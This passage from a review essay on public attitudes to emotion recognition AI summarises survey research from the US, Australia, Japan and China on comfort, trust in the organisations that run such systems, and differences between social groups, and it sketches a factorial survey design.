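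Whether purpose is a sixth parameter or part of the transmission principle affects what people are asked to consent to. If every description of a flow must include a purpose, a company can't ask employees to consent to "emotion analysis" in general. Roemmich and Andalibi want people to be able to agree to one purpose and refuse another, for both the raw data and the inferences. They also propose that organisations should have to show a benefit before they start, and should not reuse the results. They call this approach inference minimisation.

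Prégent argues in a 2026 doctoral thesis at Leiden University that a system violates emotional privacy when it defeats a person's "expressive ability", an interest that the leading theories of informational privacy do not fully cover. If that is right, a longer list of parameters may not be enough, because part of the harm concerns the person's own expression, not just where the information goes.

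### Reasons workers give

After each set of scenarios, respondents described in their own words the benefits and harms they expected, any other concerns, and how their own identity had shaped their answers. *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, analyses 395 of the answers about work, from the representative sample and a random selection of the minoritised sample.

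About 32% of these people saw no benefit to themselves, although they had just read 14 purposes that mostly sounded helpful. Of those who saw no benefit, 71.7% had a marginalised identity. But the researchers had deliberately included many marginalised workers, and going by the make-up of the two samples, perhaps seven in ten of all 395 people had such an identity. If so, marginalised workers were no more likely than others to see no benefit.

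The other two thirds named benefits. They thought an employer might notice stress and act on it, improve the working environment, help people perform better or make less biased decisions. Nearly a third of participants saw some value in giving the organisation the information it would need to improve its mental health support. Many of the same people also listed harms. In a summary for the University of Michigan School of Information, Andalibi reports that 51% raised privacy concerns, 36% feared that employers would accept wrong inferences as true, and 33% feared unjust decisions about their jobs. Participants raised these worries unprompted, so the shares who would agree with them if asked are probably higher.

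One participant with several health conditions wrote that being analysed for signs of poor mental health "would ironically have a negative effect on my mental health".

The answers also help to explain why, of the workplace purposes, participants were most comfortable with identifying employees who might harm themselves or others. They could see the value of preventing such harm, but only if the inferences were accurate and the employer used them for nothing else. They worried that the software would flag innocent people and that employers would find other uses for the results. The scenarios mentioned neither risk, so some of the extra comfort may depend on conditions that real employers would not meet.

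In an earlier interview study about wellbeing features on social networks, also part of Roemmich's dissertation, social media users set similar limits. They made exceptions for academic research, wider access to support and the prevention of egregious harm. Their acceptance depended on accuracy, sensitivity to context and a good outcome. They also valued things they thought only people could offer, such as authentic care.

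In a smaller study, *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers, who saw the technology as a deep violation of privacy. They considered their feelings sensitive and none of their employer's business. They also expected the technology to police emotional labour, the effort of showing the feelings a job requires whatever the worker feels. The researchers' poster gives the example of workers who have to smile while they are sad or upset. Software could check for a forced smile all day, while a manager sees one only now and then.

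Workers can also use emotional labour as a defence, keeping up a cheerful face so that the system detects nothing wrong. Some of the 395 survey respondents expected to do this, while others said they would refuse, for example by quitting. Both responses undermine the employer's stated aim. If staff perform for the camera, which is extra work for them, the software records the performance, and an employer who wanted to find exhausted staff will see a contented workforce.

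The interviewees described psychological harm, loss of autonomy, and damage to their reputations and relationships at work. They also described an unequal burden on women and people of colour, from whom employers may expect more emotional labour. Better software would not remove most of these harms. Roemmich argues in the dissertation that the only remedy for the direct psychological harms and the loss of autonomy is for organisations not to adopt the technology.

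Fifteen interviews can't show how common any of these views are, but their main point, that an employer has no good reason to know how workers feel, matches the larger set of written answers. Manipulation seems to matter less here than it did when the British focus groups discussed social media and toys. Nobody in those groups raised it about the tool that evaluates sales calls. An employer can do harm just by believing a score, without exploiting anyone's feelings.

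### Reasons patients give

Roemmich, Corvite and colleagues (2024), in *Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare*, analysed the answers about health care from the same survey. Participants saw more possible benefits in this setting. They thought the software could improve mental health care, give providers a better understanding of their patients, make it easier to disclose a problem and help prevent harm.

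Some participants had struggled to get providers to take their mental health seriously, and they hoped that a machine's reading might carry weight where their own word had not. Most of the participants had a minoritised identity. This may be why an earlier diagnosis of mental illness lowered comfort in the representative sample but had no clear effect in the minoritised one (−0.55, which could be chance), since people whose doctors already listen to them have less to gain from such a reading.

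Participants also feared that providers would believe the software over the patient, and that wrong inferences would lead to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. In mental health care, much of the evidence is the patient's own account, which a system designed to infer feelings could directly contradict. Roemmich and Andalibi suggest this is why people preferred its use in diagnosing neurological disorders, where scans and physical examinations already count for more. They call this a guess, since none of the written answers addressed the difference.

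Others worried that software looking for signs of self-harm would put mentally ill people under more surveillance, and that a false alarm could lead to involuntary commitment to a hospital. This may be why the two purposes of preventing harm, which did so well at work, added nothing in health care. Respondents could imagine a dangerous colleague at work, but as patients they would be the ones under suspicion.

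Participants also expected to lose human contact as automated tips and therapy programs replaced time with a provider. Roemmich describes this fear as the loss of the "human" in human medicine, as market values replace those of the relationship between patient and provider. It would explain why the therapy program ranked last in health care. At work, the same program slightly raised comfort, perhaps because managers rarely provide therapy, so a chatbot would not replace any human contact.

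Participants also raised confidentiality, even though the scenarios had promised it. They did not want providers to share their inferred emotions with outsiders, including academic researchers. In the United States, health care and work are also closely linked because many people get their care through an employer's health plan. A patient could accept an inference in a clinic but fear the same inference at work.

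### Job applicants

Job applicants have the same reasons to worry as employees and even less power to act on them. An employee can complain, join with colleagues or act cheerful for months, while an applicant gets one interview and may never learn that software scored it. In the survey of eleven settings, job interviews were among those that made Americans most uneasy, and fewer studies have asked applicants why.

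Vendors market the software as a solution to employers' problems. In a study of emotion AI hiring services that also appears in the dissertation, Roemmich groups these problems as inaccurate hiring, candidates who don't fit, and candidates who aren't authentic. Treating inauthenticity as a problem conflicts with what workers said about protecting themselves. An applicant who hides nerves behind a confident manner is following most interview advice and doing what employees do to keep their feelings private, but vendors that promise to detect inauthenticity treat this self-control as a defect.

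In 2024, Cassidy Pyle, Roemmich and Andalibi studied the applicants' perspective on recorded interviews that software analyses for emotion. They used the idea of organisational justice, which concerns whether people think an organisation's decisions, procedures and treatment of them are fair. Fairness is a more demanding test than privacy, because an applicant who willingly shows enthusiasm on camera gives up little privacy but can still object if the software reads some groups' enthusiasm less accurately than others'. Corvite and colleagues cite another survey of job-seekers, by Mantello and others, which suggests that without regulation the technology may put more stress on applicants who are marginalised by ethnicity, gender or class, because current systems are unlikely to allow for differences between people.

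Respondents to the workplace questions named less bias as a possible benefit, and applicants who expect prejudice from a human interviewer could still reasonably prefer software that treats everyone alike. Whether it does depends on how accurate it is for people like them, which they cannot check from one interview.

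## Which organisations people trust to run these systems

In the experiment by Roemmich and Andalibi, Americans rated the same emotion recognition software about 17 points lower when an employer ran it than when a health-care provider did. Many other organisations might run such a system, and they can also share its inferences. A clinic could pass a mood score to an insurer, or an app could sell one to a data broker, a company that gathers and sells personal information.

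### Who receives the emotion data

Ingber, Haimson and Andalibi (2025), in *Distinguishing Emotion AI*, asked Americans which recipients worried them and how sensitive they considered each kind of data the software uses. They also compared views of emotion AI with views of AI in general and looked for differences by identity. The figures here are second-hand, from a summary of the same title by Own Your AI, a company that sells AI services. The summary omits the sample size and question wording, so the figures need some caution.

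Respondents worried most about data brokers, future employers and governments. Their concern about brokers averaged 5.35 on a seven-point scale. The summary gives no average for any other recipient, so it is unclear how much more brokers worried respondents than the least worrying recipients did.

Own Your AI links these worries to the power organisations have over people. A future employer can reject someone without giving a reason, and a government can investigate them or stop a benefit. A broker can't do these things itself, but it can sell a person's score to organisations that can, and the person would probably never learn who bought it. Brokers also have no purpose beyond resale, so nobody can judge in advance how the inference will be used. Future employers are a particular worry for systems that infer mood. One irritated face in a meeting is of little use to the next employer, but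 a record of three low months could lead them to reject someone long after that person had recovered.

*Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (Chowdhary, Shore Ingber and Andalibi, 2025) reviews technical research on privacy and finds that it treats the input data as sensitive but rarely the inferred emotions. A broker or employer receives the inferred emotions rather than the video, so ViaQuatro's defence in São Paulo, that its system stored no images, would do little to reassure someone who worries about who receives the results.

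Ingber and her colleagues' respondents rated eleven kinds of input data from 1 to 7 for sensitivity.

| Input data | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Precise location | 5.68 |
| Spoken words | 5.55 |
| Digital communications | 5.46 |
| Facial expressions | 5.44 |
| Voice | 5.38 |
| Written words | 5.32 |
| Eye movement | 5.23 |
| Device usage | 5.20 |
| Biometric data other than the face | 5.16 |
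| Body movement | 5.13 |
| General environment | 4.78 |

All the averages except the one for the general environment are within 0.55 points of each other. Digital communications and facial expressions have nearly equal averages, which supports McStay's 2015 finding that Britons objected about equally to the analysis of their pictures and of their faces. The table also separates speech from writing, which Roemmich and Andalibi's experiment could not do. People rated what they say aloud as slightly more sensitive than what they write, and the sound of their voice fell in between.

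Precise location ranked first, although it reveals little about how someone feels. Respondents may have been rating how much they would mind anyone having the data for any reason. If so, the ranking is better evidence of attitudes to privacy in general than of attitudes to emotion recognition.

Respondents viewed emotion AI 1.49 points more negatively than AI in general. The summary doesn't give the scale for this comparison, but if it had seven points, like the other scales, the gap is about a quarter of the range. Polls about AI more broadly, such as the European one on AI in the workplace, would then greatly understate opposition to emotion recognition.

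How sensitive people considered the data depended partly on their identity. The summary compares groups on seven of the eleven kinds of data. Neurodivergent respondents rated all seven as more sensitive than other people did, gender minorities five, and disabled people two. This is a problem for companies that want to reduce bias in their software by collecting more data from under-represented groups, because people in these groups especially mind giving it.

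### Australians trust the police more than businesses

The most recent national figures on trust come from a 2026 survey by Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, which asked 1,504 people how trustworthy various organisations were to collect and use biometric information. Some 70% considered border security trustworthy, 66% the police and 60% government agencies, but only 13% considered businesses trustworthy, down from 24% in 2023. Around half of the 2026 respondents called businesses untrustworthy.

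An eleven-point fall is too large to be chance. The OAIC's change of panel probably doesn't explain all of it either, because trust in the public bodies stayed about the same.

Australians are more comfortable with some kinds of business using biometrics than others. In the same survey, 55% were comfortable using biometrics to verify their identity for everyday banking, compared with 56% for government services and 27% for "business services". People may be more comfortable with banks because a bank's face check protects the customer's money.

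The OAIC also asked which organisations people expect to use AI more responsibly with personal information. Respondents chose government agencies (72%), health services (69%) and banks (68%) far more often than social media platforms (39%), not-for-profit organisations (38%) and online retailers (35%). The question is ambiguous, since a respondent might choose health services out of trust or because they demand more of them. Still, the low figure for not-for-profits suggests that having no shareholders isn't enough for people to see an organisation the way they see health services.

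Researchers from Monash University and the Australian National University surveyed 2,006 adults about facial recognition in April and May 2024. The sample was nationally representative, according to Smith, O'Malley and O'Neill in *Australian public attitudes to facial recognition technology*. The table combines results from Information Age, Monash University's *New survey finds only a quarter of Australians understand facial recognition technology* and Government News' *Most support government use of facial recognition*. A dash means these accounts name no organisation.

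| Organisation | Purpose | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency workers | Identify the bodies of victims of disaster or war | 80% |
| Police | Identify criminal suspects | about 75% |
| – | Check age for online gambling | 61% |
| Government | Give access to services | 57% |
| – | Check age for online pornography | 51% |
| Employers | Monitor productivity | 16% |
| Retailers | Track shoppers and target adverts at them | about 15% |

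Mark Andrejevic, who led the research, titled an article on the findings *Australians like facial recognition for ID but don't want it used for surveillance* (Andrejevic, 2024). That description fits most of the table, but three quarters of respondents supported naming a suspect from CCTV footage, which is also surveillance. FindBiometrics' *Australian Survey Sheds Light on Public's View of FRT* focuses instead on the organisations, reporting that respondents were broadly happy for police and health-care providers to use the technology but uneasy about private technology companies. Only 17% trusted companies such as Google and Facebook to manage and protect facial recognition data, the lowest figure for any organisation.

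People can support a use of facial recognition without trusting the organisation that runs it. Although 57% supported facial recognition for government services, fewer than half trusted government departments with it. Someone may find logging in with their face easier than remembering a password and still doubt that the department will keep the image safe. Two years later, the OAIC found that 60% trusted government agencies, but the questions differed, so this doesn't show that trust rose. In both surveys, far more people trusted public bodies than trusted the companies.

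The 2024 survey also asked about face analysis, which infers characteristics such as age or mood from a person's face and was the closest topic in the survey to emotion recognition. Respondents were less familiar and less comfortable with face analysis, and with searching for one face among many, than with a simple identity check. They also worried more about errors, mass surveillance and whether the operator would keep the data secure. Information Age quotes this finding without percentages. The finding suggests that trust in the operator matters more when the technology interprets people than when it only checks their identity.

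Only about a quarter of respondents said they knew a fair bit or a lot about facial recognition, including one in twenty who said "a lot". Nine in ten wanted to know when and where an organisation was using it on them, and to have the chance to consent.

### Police and advertisers in the United States

*U.S. Adult Perspectives on Facial Images, DNA, and Other Biometrics* (Katsanis, Claes and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 4,048 American adults in late 2020. About half of them rated eight uses of facial recognition as acceptable or unacceptable, or said they weren't sure. The only use that a majority accepted was law enforcement agencies assessing security threats in public spaces (54.4%), and the only one that a majority found unacceptable was advertisers seeing how people respond to public advertising displays (52.0%).

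Both majorities are slim. The margin of error is about two points either way, so the true figure for advertisers might be 50%. About a quarter of respondents were unsure about each use. Respondents came from paid online panels, so true acceptance may be lower. Only 9.1% accepted all eight uses and 5.9% rejected all eight. The other 85% either distinguished between uses or were unsure about at least some of them.

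Katsanis and colleagues also asked all 4,048 people whom they trusted to use facial images responsibly. The most trusted were health-care providers (68.1%) and health researchers (66.4%). Most people also trusted the police and intelligence agencies. Most did not trust advertisers, technology companies, retailers or state, federal and foreign governments.

The results for governments look contradictory, since the police and intelligence agencies are part of the government. Katsanis and her co-authors take this as a sign that people fear function creep. The names of the organisations may also affect the answers, because people respond partly to what they assume an organisation will do. "Police" brings to mind catching criminals, whereas "the federal government" could mean almost anything.

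### Does this carry over to emotion?

The trust figures above concern biometric data in general or facial recognition, not emotion recognition. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Gender and the Machine* argues that the debates about facial recognition and emotion recognition can't really be separated, because both technologies use the same cameras and begin with the same steps. An organisation that already has the cameras to match faces to a watchlist mostly just has to switch on another classifier to label people with words such as "stressed".

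That is a good argument for regulating the two together, but people could still judge them differently. The advertising scenario is some evidence that opinion carries over, because watching how people respond to a display is close to emotion recognition. The scenario resembles what ViaQuatro did in São Paulo, and it was the only one of the eight uses that most Americans rejected. People also seem to trust much the same organisations with very different kinds of data. When Katsanis and colleagues asked about DNA instead of facial images, people still trusted health professionals most, and most still distrusted advertisers and technology companies.

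Employers and schools are the exception. Most Americans trusted them with facial images but not with DNA. Perhaps people think an employer can reasonably hold a photograph for a staff pass, but not data that reveals more. They seem to see emotions as more like DNA than like photographs. In Pew's poll, seven in ten Americans opposed employers using face recognition to analyse expressions, and Roemmich and Andalibi's respondents gave employers about 32 points out of 100. These results are much worse for employers than the facial recognition results would lead one to expect.

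The American figures on trust in governments apply more readily to emotion recognition. Most people distrusted state and federal governments with facial images, and Ingber and her colleagues' respondents named governments among the most worrying recipients of emotion data. Trust in the police is less certain to apply, because the British survey mentioned earlier found far more support for using biometrics to catch suspects than comfort with using them to judge truthfulness. Doubts about the software could also lower trust. More than 82% of Katsanis's respondents thought facial recognition effective at identifying people, but only 50.3% thought it effective at detecting emotions.

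The most and least trusted organisations are probably the same for emotion recognition as for face recognition, with health care well ahead of advertisers and technology companies, but the percentages don't carry over. Australians were more uncomfortable with software that assesses emotions than with any other biometric analysis the OAIC listed, so the share of people who trust an organisation to check faces at a border is a poor guide to how many would let it read feelings there.

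Real systems also involve organisations that people trust alongside ones they don't. According to documents that campaigners obtained, Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, and train operators trialled Amazon software at several major stations to infer passengers' age, gender and emotions. The documents suggested that the data could later be used for advertising. A passenger might trust the railway, distrust Amazon and object most to the advertisers. Katsanis and colleagues raise the same problem about hospitals that work with technology companies and call for research on it.

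### Organisation and purpose change together

A review of 15 studies from the United States, Britain and Australia, described in Glasswings' *In your face* (2024), found that acceptance of facial recognition depends on who uses it and where. It tends to be controversial in shops but meets little resistance in airports. But airports and shops differ in more than who runs them. Airports check faces for security, at a point where travellers already expect to show a passport, and the results can't easily end up in a marketing database.

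The same problem affects nearly every comparison so far. Americans accepted police looking for threats and rejected advertisers watching reactions, but these uses differed in both organisation and purpose, so purpose alone might explain the responses. In the 2024 Australian survey, the uses with the most support combine a public service with a protective purpose, and those with the least combine a private company with a commercial purpose.

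A few results compare two purposes for the same kind of organisation, with little else changed, so the gaps between them come from the purpose. In the OAIC survey, 39% were comfortable with shops recognising people to exclude them for past behaviour, but only 11% with shops recognising people to recommend products. In the American survey, 54.8% were comfortable with retailers spotting people they had banned, while 63.2% were uncomfortable with retailers tracking shoppers for later advertising.

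Other comparisons show that the organisation matters too. In Australia, 47% were comfortable with pubs and other licensed venues excluding people for past behaviour, eight points more than with shops doing so. Comfort with using biometrics to access government services and business services differed by 29 points. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the organisation. For example, a pub that bars a violent customer protects other customers, whereas a shop that bars a thief mainly protects its stock. None of these results concerns emotion recognition.

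Biometric Update's *Australian Retail Council says shoppers in favor of facial recognition* reports a 2026 poll of more than 2,000 voters, in which 86% thought facial recognition would be effective in helping police identify and prosecute offenders, and more than 75% thought it would help shop workers feel safer. These results show that voters expect the technology to work for a purpose most people like, but they don't show whether shoppers trust shops to run it. The council represents retailers, so the choice of questions may be deliberate.

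For emotion recognition, Roemmich and Andalibi came closest to separating the effect of the organisation from the effect of the purpose, because they gave the employer and the health-care provider almost the same list of purposes. Trust in the organisation predicted comfort better than any purpose did. But respondents imagined themselves as employees in one case and patients in the other, so the 17-point gap includes any difference between being at work and seeking treatment.

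### A design that could separate them

Researchers could keep the respondent's position fixed and vary both the organisation and its purpose. For example, either the public transport authority or an advertising company could run a camera that infers passengers' emotions on a station platform. The purpose could be either to find passengers in distress so that staff can help them, or to measure how passengers respond to adverts. All four combinations are believable, since transport authorities earn money from advertising and an advertising company's screens could alert station staff.

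Each respondent would read one of the four versions, chosen at random, and rate their comfort from 0 to 100. Every version would describe the same camera, software error rate, platform notice and time before deletion, and in each one only the organisation running the camera would see the results. The invented averages below illustrate four possible outcomes.

| What drives comfort | Authority, helping | Authority, adverts | Company, helping | Company, adverts |
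|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the organisation | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Only the purpose | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Both, separately | 60 | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| A good purpose, but only from a trusted organisation | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The left-hand and right-hand columns of numbers each have the same value in all four rows. They show the combinations that most surveys cover, a trusted body with a helpful purpose and a company with a commercial one. A survey limited to these would find 60 and 30 whichever explanation was true, so the two middle columns are needed to tell the explanations apart.

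A researcher measures the effect of the organisation by comparing the authority with the company for the same purpose, and the effect of the purpose by comparing helping with adverts for the same organisation. In the third row, changing from the authority to the company lowers acceptance by 15 points, and changing from helping to adverts lowers it by another 15, whichever changes first. In the last row, the gap between the two organisations is 30 points for helping and zero for adverts. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the size of one effect depends on the other factor. It would mean that the advertising company gains nothing by offering to help distressed passengers, and that the authority loses its whole advantage once it uses the camera for adverts.

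Real averages would be less tidy, and detecting an interaction takes more people than detecting a simple difference. In Roemmich and Andalibi's experiment, comfort with health-care uses had a standard deviation of about 32 points. With that much spread, a study would need about 320 people for each version, or nearly 1,300 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point interaction. The OAIC's 2026 survey, the Monash survey and the American survey were all larger than that. Researchers could use fewer people by having everyone rate all four versions, as Roemmich and Andalibi did with their scenarios, but respondents would then see what was being varied and might exaggerate the differences.

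Even with this design, respondents may not believe the scenario. If told that an advertising company will use the camera only to find people in distress, many would suspect that it will also measure reactions to adverts, and a low rating would then reflect the purpose they expect rather than the stated one. Researchers could ask afterwards whether respondents thought the organisation would use the results for anything else. They could also tell half of each group that an independent inspector checks how the organisation uses the camera. If this raised the company's rating for helping people in distress towards the authority's, the company's lower rating would be mostly due to what people suspect it of doing with the results.

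## Differences between social groups and countries

Age produced one of the widest gaps between groups in these surveys. In McStay's 2015 survey, Britons over 65 were about twice as likely as those aged 18 to 24 to reject emotion recognition. Studies by the University of Michigan group, which has done much of the American research, compare people by race, gender and disability but provide less evidence on age. Roemmich and Andalibi matched one of their samples to the US population by age, but did not include age in their model of comfort.

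### Race, gender and disability in the United States

In its announcement of the survey of eleven settings, the University of Michigan School of Information reported significantly lower comfort among marginalised communities, "such as minorities and individuals with disabilities". It also reported that people of colour were more comfortable than white people in most settings, with exceptions such as public spaces and job interviews. These statements contradict each other if "minorities" means racial minorities.

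In a 2025 talk described by the Edinburgh Futures Institute, Andalibi broke down survey results on emotion AI at work by group. Disabled, trans and non-binary respondents were less comfortable with it, and cisgender women (women whose gender matches the sex assigned to them at birth) were less positive than cisgender men. People of colour were more positive than white respondents. The university's summary put groups whose views differed in opposite directions under one heading.

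The same pattern appears in attitudes to AI in general. *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* (Haimson, 2025) describes a survey that asked Americans whether AI would improve their lives or work and whether they expected to use it. The team recruited extra trans, non-binary, disabled and racial minority respondents. The survey had 742 respondents in all, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025).

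| Group | Emotion recognition | AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| People of colour, compared with white people | More comfortable in most settings | More positive, especially Black respondents |
| Women, compared with men | Less positive | Less positive |
| Trans and non-binary people | Less comfortable with its use at work | Negative, with non-binary people the most negative group |
| Disabled people | Less comfortable with its use at work | More negative, especially neurodivergent people and people with mental health conditions |

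Andalibi and Haimson worked on both surveys or on closely related ones, so the agreement between the two columns is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate teams would be. None of these accounts gives the size of the differences, and a statistically significant difference can be small. With 300 people in each of two groups, and ratings as spread out as in Roemmich and Andalibi's experiment, a gap of about five points out of 100 would be significant.

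Roemmich and Andalibi report almost identical average comfort in their two samples, but marginalised participants had stronger privacy concerns and were more positive about purposes that could widen access to support and care. The averages may match partly because the minoritised sample combined people of colour, trans and non-binary people, and people with experience of mental illness. If people of colour gave higher ratings than white people and the other groups gave lower ones, the overall average would hardly change.

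The concerns of gender minorities are easiest to see in job interviews. In a companion study that Andalibi described in the talk, transgender jobseekers considered interviews scored by emotion recognition significantly less fair than cisgender men did, in both procedure and outcome. Haimson notes that facial recognition often misclassifies trans and non-binary people. Applicants who have experienced this have little reason to expect software to judge their enthusiasm more accurately.

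### Fearing misuse and seeing more to gain

People of colour have good reason to expect errors too. Dorn and Chance (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested software that detects emotion in tweets. African American readers fluent in African American Vernacular English judged the tweets written in that dialect. A widely used model called SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in General American English and 60% of those in the African American dialect. The software also tended to detect more anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents. A police force that used it to look for trouble would send more officers to those neighbourhoods, even if the residents were no angrier than people elsewhere.

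People of colour can know that emotion recognition software may be biased and still be more comfortable with it than white respondents, because the alternative is usually a person, who may be biased too. Some of the patients in Roemmich and Andalibi's survey hoped that a machine's reading would help them convince providers who had not taken their mental health seriously. If a woman's doctor keeps dismissing her depression, a low mood score might get her treatment, but she might also lose a job if her employer saw it. A patient whose doctor already listens faces the same risk at work and benefits much less in the clinic. The first woman's risk at work may be greater, though, if her employer is as prejudiced as her doctor.

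This would explain why public spaces and job interviews were exceptions. A camera in a square does little for the people it films, and a false reading of anger could bring a security guard. In an interview, a false reading could mean rejection. But people of colour were more comfortable in most of the eleven settings, probably including some, such as consumer research, that offer respondents little. The explanation also predicts that people with mental health conditions, who could gain a good deal from better care, would be more positive than others, but they were more negative in Haimson's survey of attitudes to AI in general.

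Haimson suggests that Black respondents' answers may reflect a "pragmatic or hopeful openness" to technology, even in the face of harm, and recommends interviews to find out. Another possible reason is that people who think of AI as a sort of person may find it less strange that it notices feelings. Cheng (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected more than 12,000 descriptions of AI from Americans over a year and found that people of colour, women and older people were more likely to describe AI as human-like. The metaphors people chose, and how warm, competent and human-like they made AI sound, accounted for 21% of the variation in trust. But women were less positive than men in both Michigan surveys, so seeing AI as human-like cannot be the whole reason.

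### Generation Z on a campus in Japan

Most of the research on young people comes from Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific University in Beppu, southern Japan, whose students come from dozens of countries. *My Boss the Computer* (Mantello, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,015 of them, from 48 countries, conducted in the second half of 2020. The researchers recruited them through 14 online classes and a student Facebook group. Most were from East Asia (486) or South-East Asia (363), and only 37 were from Europe or North America.

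Mantello and colleagues present their results as attitudes to emotional AI at work, but their main score is better evidence about attitudes to management by algorithm in general. It averages each student's answers to three questions: whether managers should use "AI/smart algorithms" to measure performance, whether they should use them to screen job applicants, and whether the student worried about protecting their autonomy at work. None of the three mentions emotion, although other questions in the survey did, so students probably had emotion recognition in mind. Scores ran from 1 (very worried) to 5 (not worried), and 52% of students were on the worried side.

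Mantello and colleagues analysed the scores with Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian model starts with a range of possible values for an effect and uses the data to narrow it. The researchers started with very wide ranges so that the students' answers would decide the result, and the estimates hardly changed when they tried different starting assumptions for one of the effects. For each effect, the model produces a spread of probable values. A computer approximated this spread by drawing 12,000 values per model. If the average of the spread is two standard deviations from zero, the probability that the effect has the same sign as the average is about 98%, provided that the model is sound.

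Mantello and colleagues compared six models of attitude by how well each predicted the score of a student left out of the calculation. The best model, by a clear margin, gave each region its own baseline. It also pulled the estimates for regions with few students towards the overall average, which is sensible when only 10 students came from Oceania and 11 from Africa. The table shows how each factor changed the score in that model, with the others held constant.

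| Factor | Change in score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra point of self-rated familiarity with AI (1 to 5) | +0.21 | 0.04 |
| Studying business instead of social sciences | +0.13 | 0.06 |
| Each step up in household income (low, middle, high) | +0.12 | 0.06 |
| Being male | +0.09 | 0.06 |
| Each extra year of study | +0.06 | 0.03 |
| Being Buddhist | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| Being Christian | −0.10 | 0.09 |
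| Being Muslim | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| Being a very religious Muslim (on top of the −0.16) | −0.24 | 0.18 |

Most of these effects are small. In the model, students from high-income homes score 0.24 points higher than students from low-income homes, on a scale that spans four points. Mantello and colleagues think that richer students may expect to become managers, who would use such tools on other people. This is a guess, because they did not ask students about their ambitions.

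Muslim students were the most worried of the religious groups, and very religious Muslim students were more worried still, by about 0.4 points in total. The estimate is imprecise because the sample had 110 Muslims and only 81 very religious students of any faith. Mantello and colleagues connect the result with discrimination against Muslims, which would make it another case of people expecting the technology to be used against them. The model adjusted for region but not for country, so some of the apparent effect of religion could be due to the countries Muslim students came from.

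Familiarity had the clearest effect. Students who felt more familiar with the technology viewed it more favourably, whereas people who tried emotion AI in the Atlanta workshops were already critical of it or became so. The results may differ because the students rated how well they knew coding, smart cities, AI and emotional AI, which someone can learn about without seeing the software misread a face. Mantello and colleagues suspect that the students who felt most familiar with the technology did not know about its biases.

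The paper claims that students fear an AI manager more than losing their job to AI, but its data don't clearly show this. Students chose three concerns from a list of nine, and 55.3% chose how machines affect "our behavior and interaction", while 46% chose unemployment. The first option could cover other concerns, such as children's screen time, as well as AI managers.

*Rethinking technological acceptance in the age of emotional AI* (Ho, 2022) reports a survey of Generation Z attitudes to the collection of data that people give off without meaning to, such as facial expressions. Acceptance depended on respondents' religion, region and the political environment in their home country. This paper also has 1,015 respondents from 48 countries and eight regions, and it uses the same statistical technique, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Ho's later thesis lists only one student survey. The two papers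 almost certainly analyse the same students, so their agreement on religion and region is one finding reported twice.

### A national survey in Japan

Ho's (2023) thesis, *Emotional artificial intelligence and its social and ethical implications in Japan*, includes a survey of a nationally representative sample. The survey covered emotional AI in workplaces, schools, children's toys, home robots, cars, mental health care, security cameras, the policing of social media, and political campaigns. For each use, Ho compared men and women, then examined other social characteristics, and then people's values and concerns. The framework combined the Technology Acceptance Model, which holds that people adopt technology they find useful and easy to use, with moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgements to a few basic concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty.

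To study health care, Ho combined national survey questions about mental health care and screening with a separate survey of clinic visitors in Beppu. Clinic visitors are closer to the real decision than a national sample because they have a doctor and a reason to be there, though one city can't represent all of Japan. To study workplaces, Ho added interviews with company representatives and workshops with citizens to the national and student surveys. Ho concludes that AI undermines trust at work and that designers pay too little attention to culture. American workers told the Michigan researchers something similar.

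Ho also concludes that people are willing to accept flawed emotional AI. This should concern regulators, because the people who tolerate errors in a survey may not be the ones harmed by them. The thesis recommends more openness about emotional AI in public places and outreach to promote the technology, especially to elderly people. Outreach might raise acceptance, but it would be hard to tell whether people were agreeing because they understood the technology or because the advertising had worked.

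The Japanese survey covers many of the same uses as the 2022 British survey, including workplaces, schools, toys, home robots, cars and political campaigns. Mantello and Ho's research was part of a project designed to compare the two countries. Both surveys used national samples, and they are the best available starting point for a fair comparison, as long as the statements respondents judged were equivalent in the two languages.

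### Home-care devices in China

The highest acceptance in this research comes from China. *Conditional acceptance of emotion-recognition-enabled smart care devices for home-based rehabilitation* (Yi, Song and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 506 adults online in February 2026 about devices that would detect states such as pain, anxiety and fatigue in people recovering or growing old at home. Of those surveyed, 86.6% were willing to try one, but 57.9% worried that their emotional data might leak or be misused, and 54.5% distrusted the software's accuracy.

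At least 44.5% of the sample were both willing to try a device and worried about the data, even if everyone who was unwilling was also worried. By the same calculation, at least 41% were willing to try a device whose accuracy they distrusted. That makes sense for a trial at home, where people can unplug a device that keeps getting things wrong, but accepting such a device from an employer would be a much bigger concession.

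If the device detected discomfort, half of respondents wanted it to ask the user what to do, and 40.1% wanted it to pause or reduce the intensity of the exercise immediately. Most (61.3%) preferred wearable sensors to alternatives such as cameras. When allowed only one choice for who should see the emotional data, 49.0% chose family, 27.3% chose doctors or caregivers, and 10.1% chose nobody. A large majority (87.2%) agreed that openness about privacy would make them more willing to use a device.

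Several features of the survey pushed the willingness figure up. Yi and colleagues recruited adults with a potential interest in such devices, or some connection to them, from a paid online panel. About 93% were 45 or younger, so hardly any were the elderly people the devices are meant for. Respondents judged a device that does not exist yet, and half of them finished the questionnaire in under four minutes.

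The question format also encouraged agreement. Some 68.4% agreed that price was the main factor in a purchase, and 85.2% agreed that accuracy and reliability mattered more than price, so at least 53.6% agreed with both statements, although they nearly contradict each other. People who agree this readily would also tend to agree that they are willing to try a device, or that they feel worry or distrust, because all three were measured by agreement with statements. The real levels of willingness, worry and distrust may therefore be lower.

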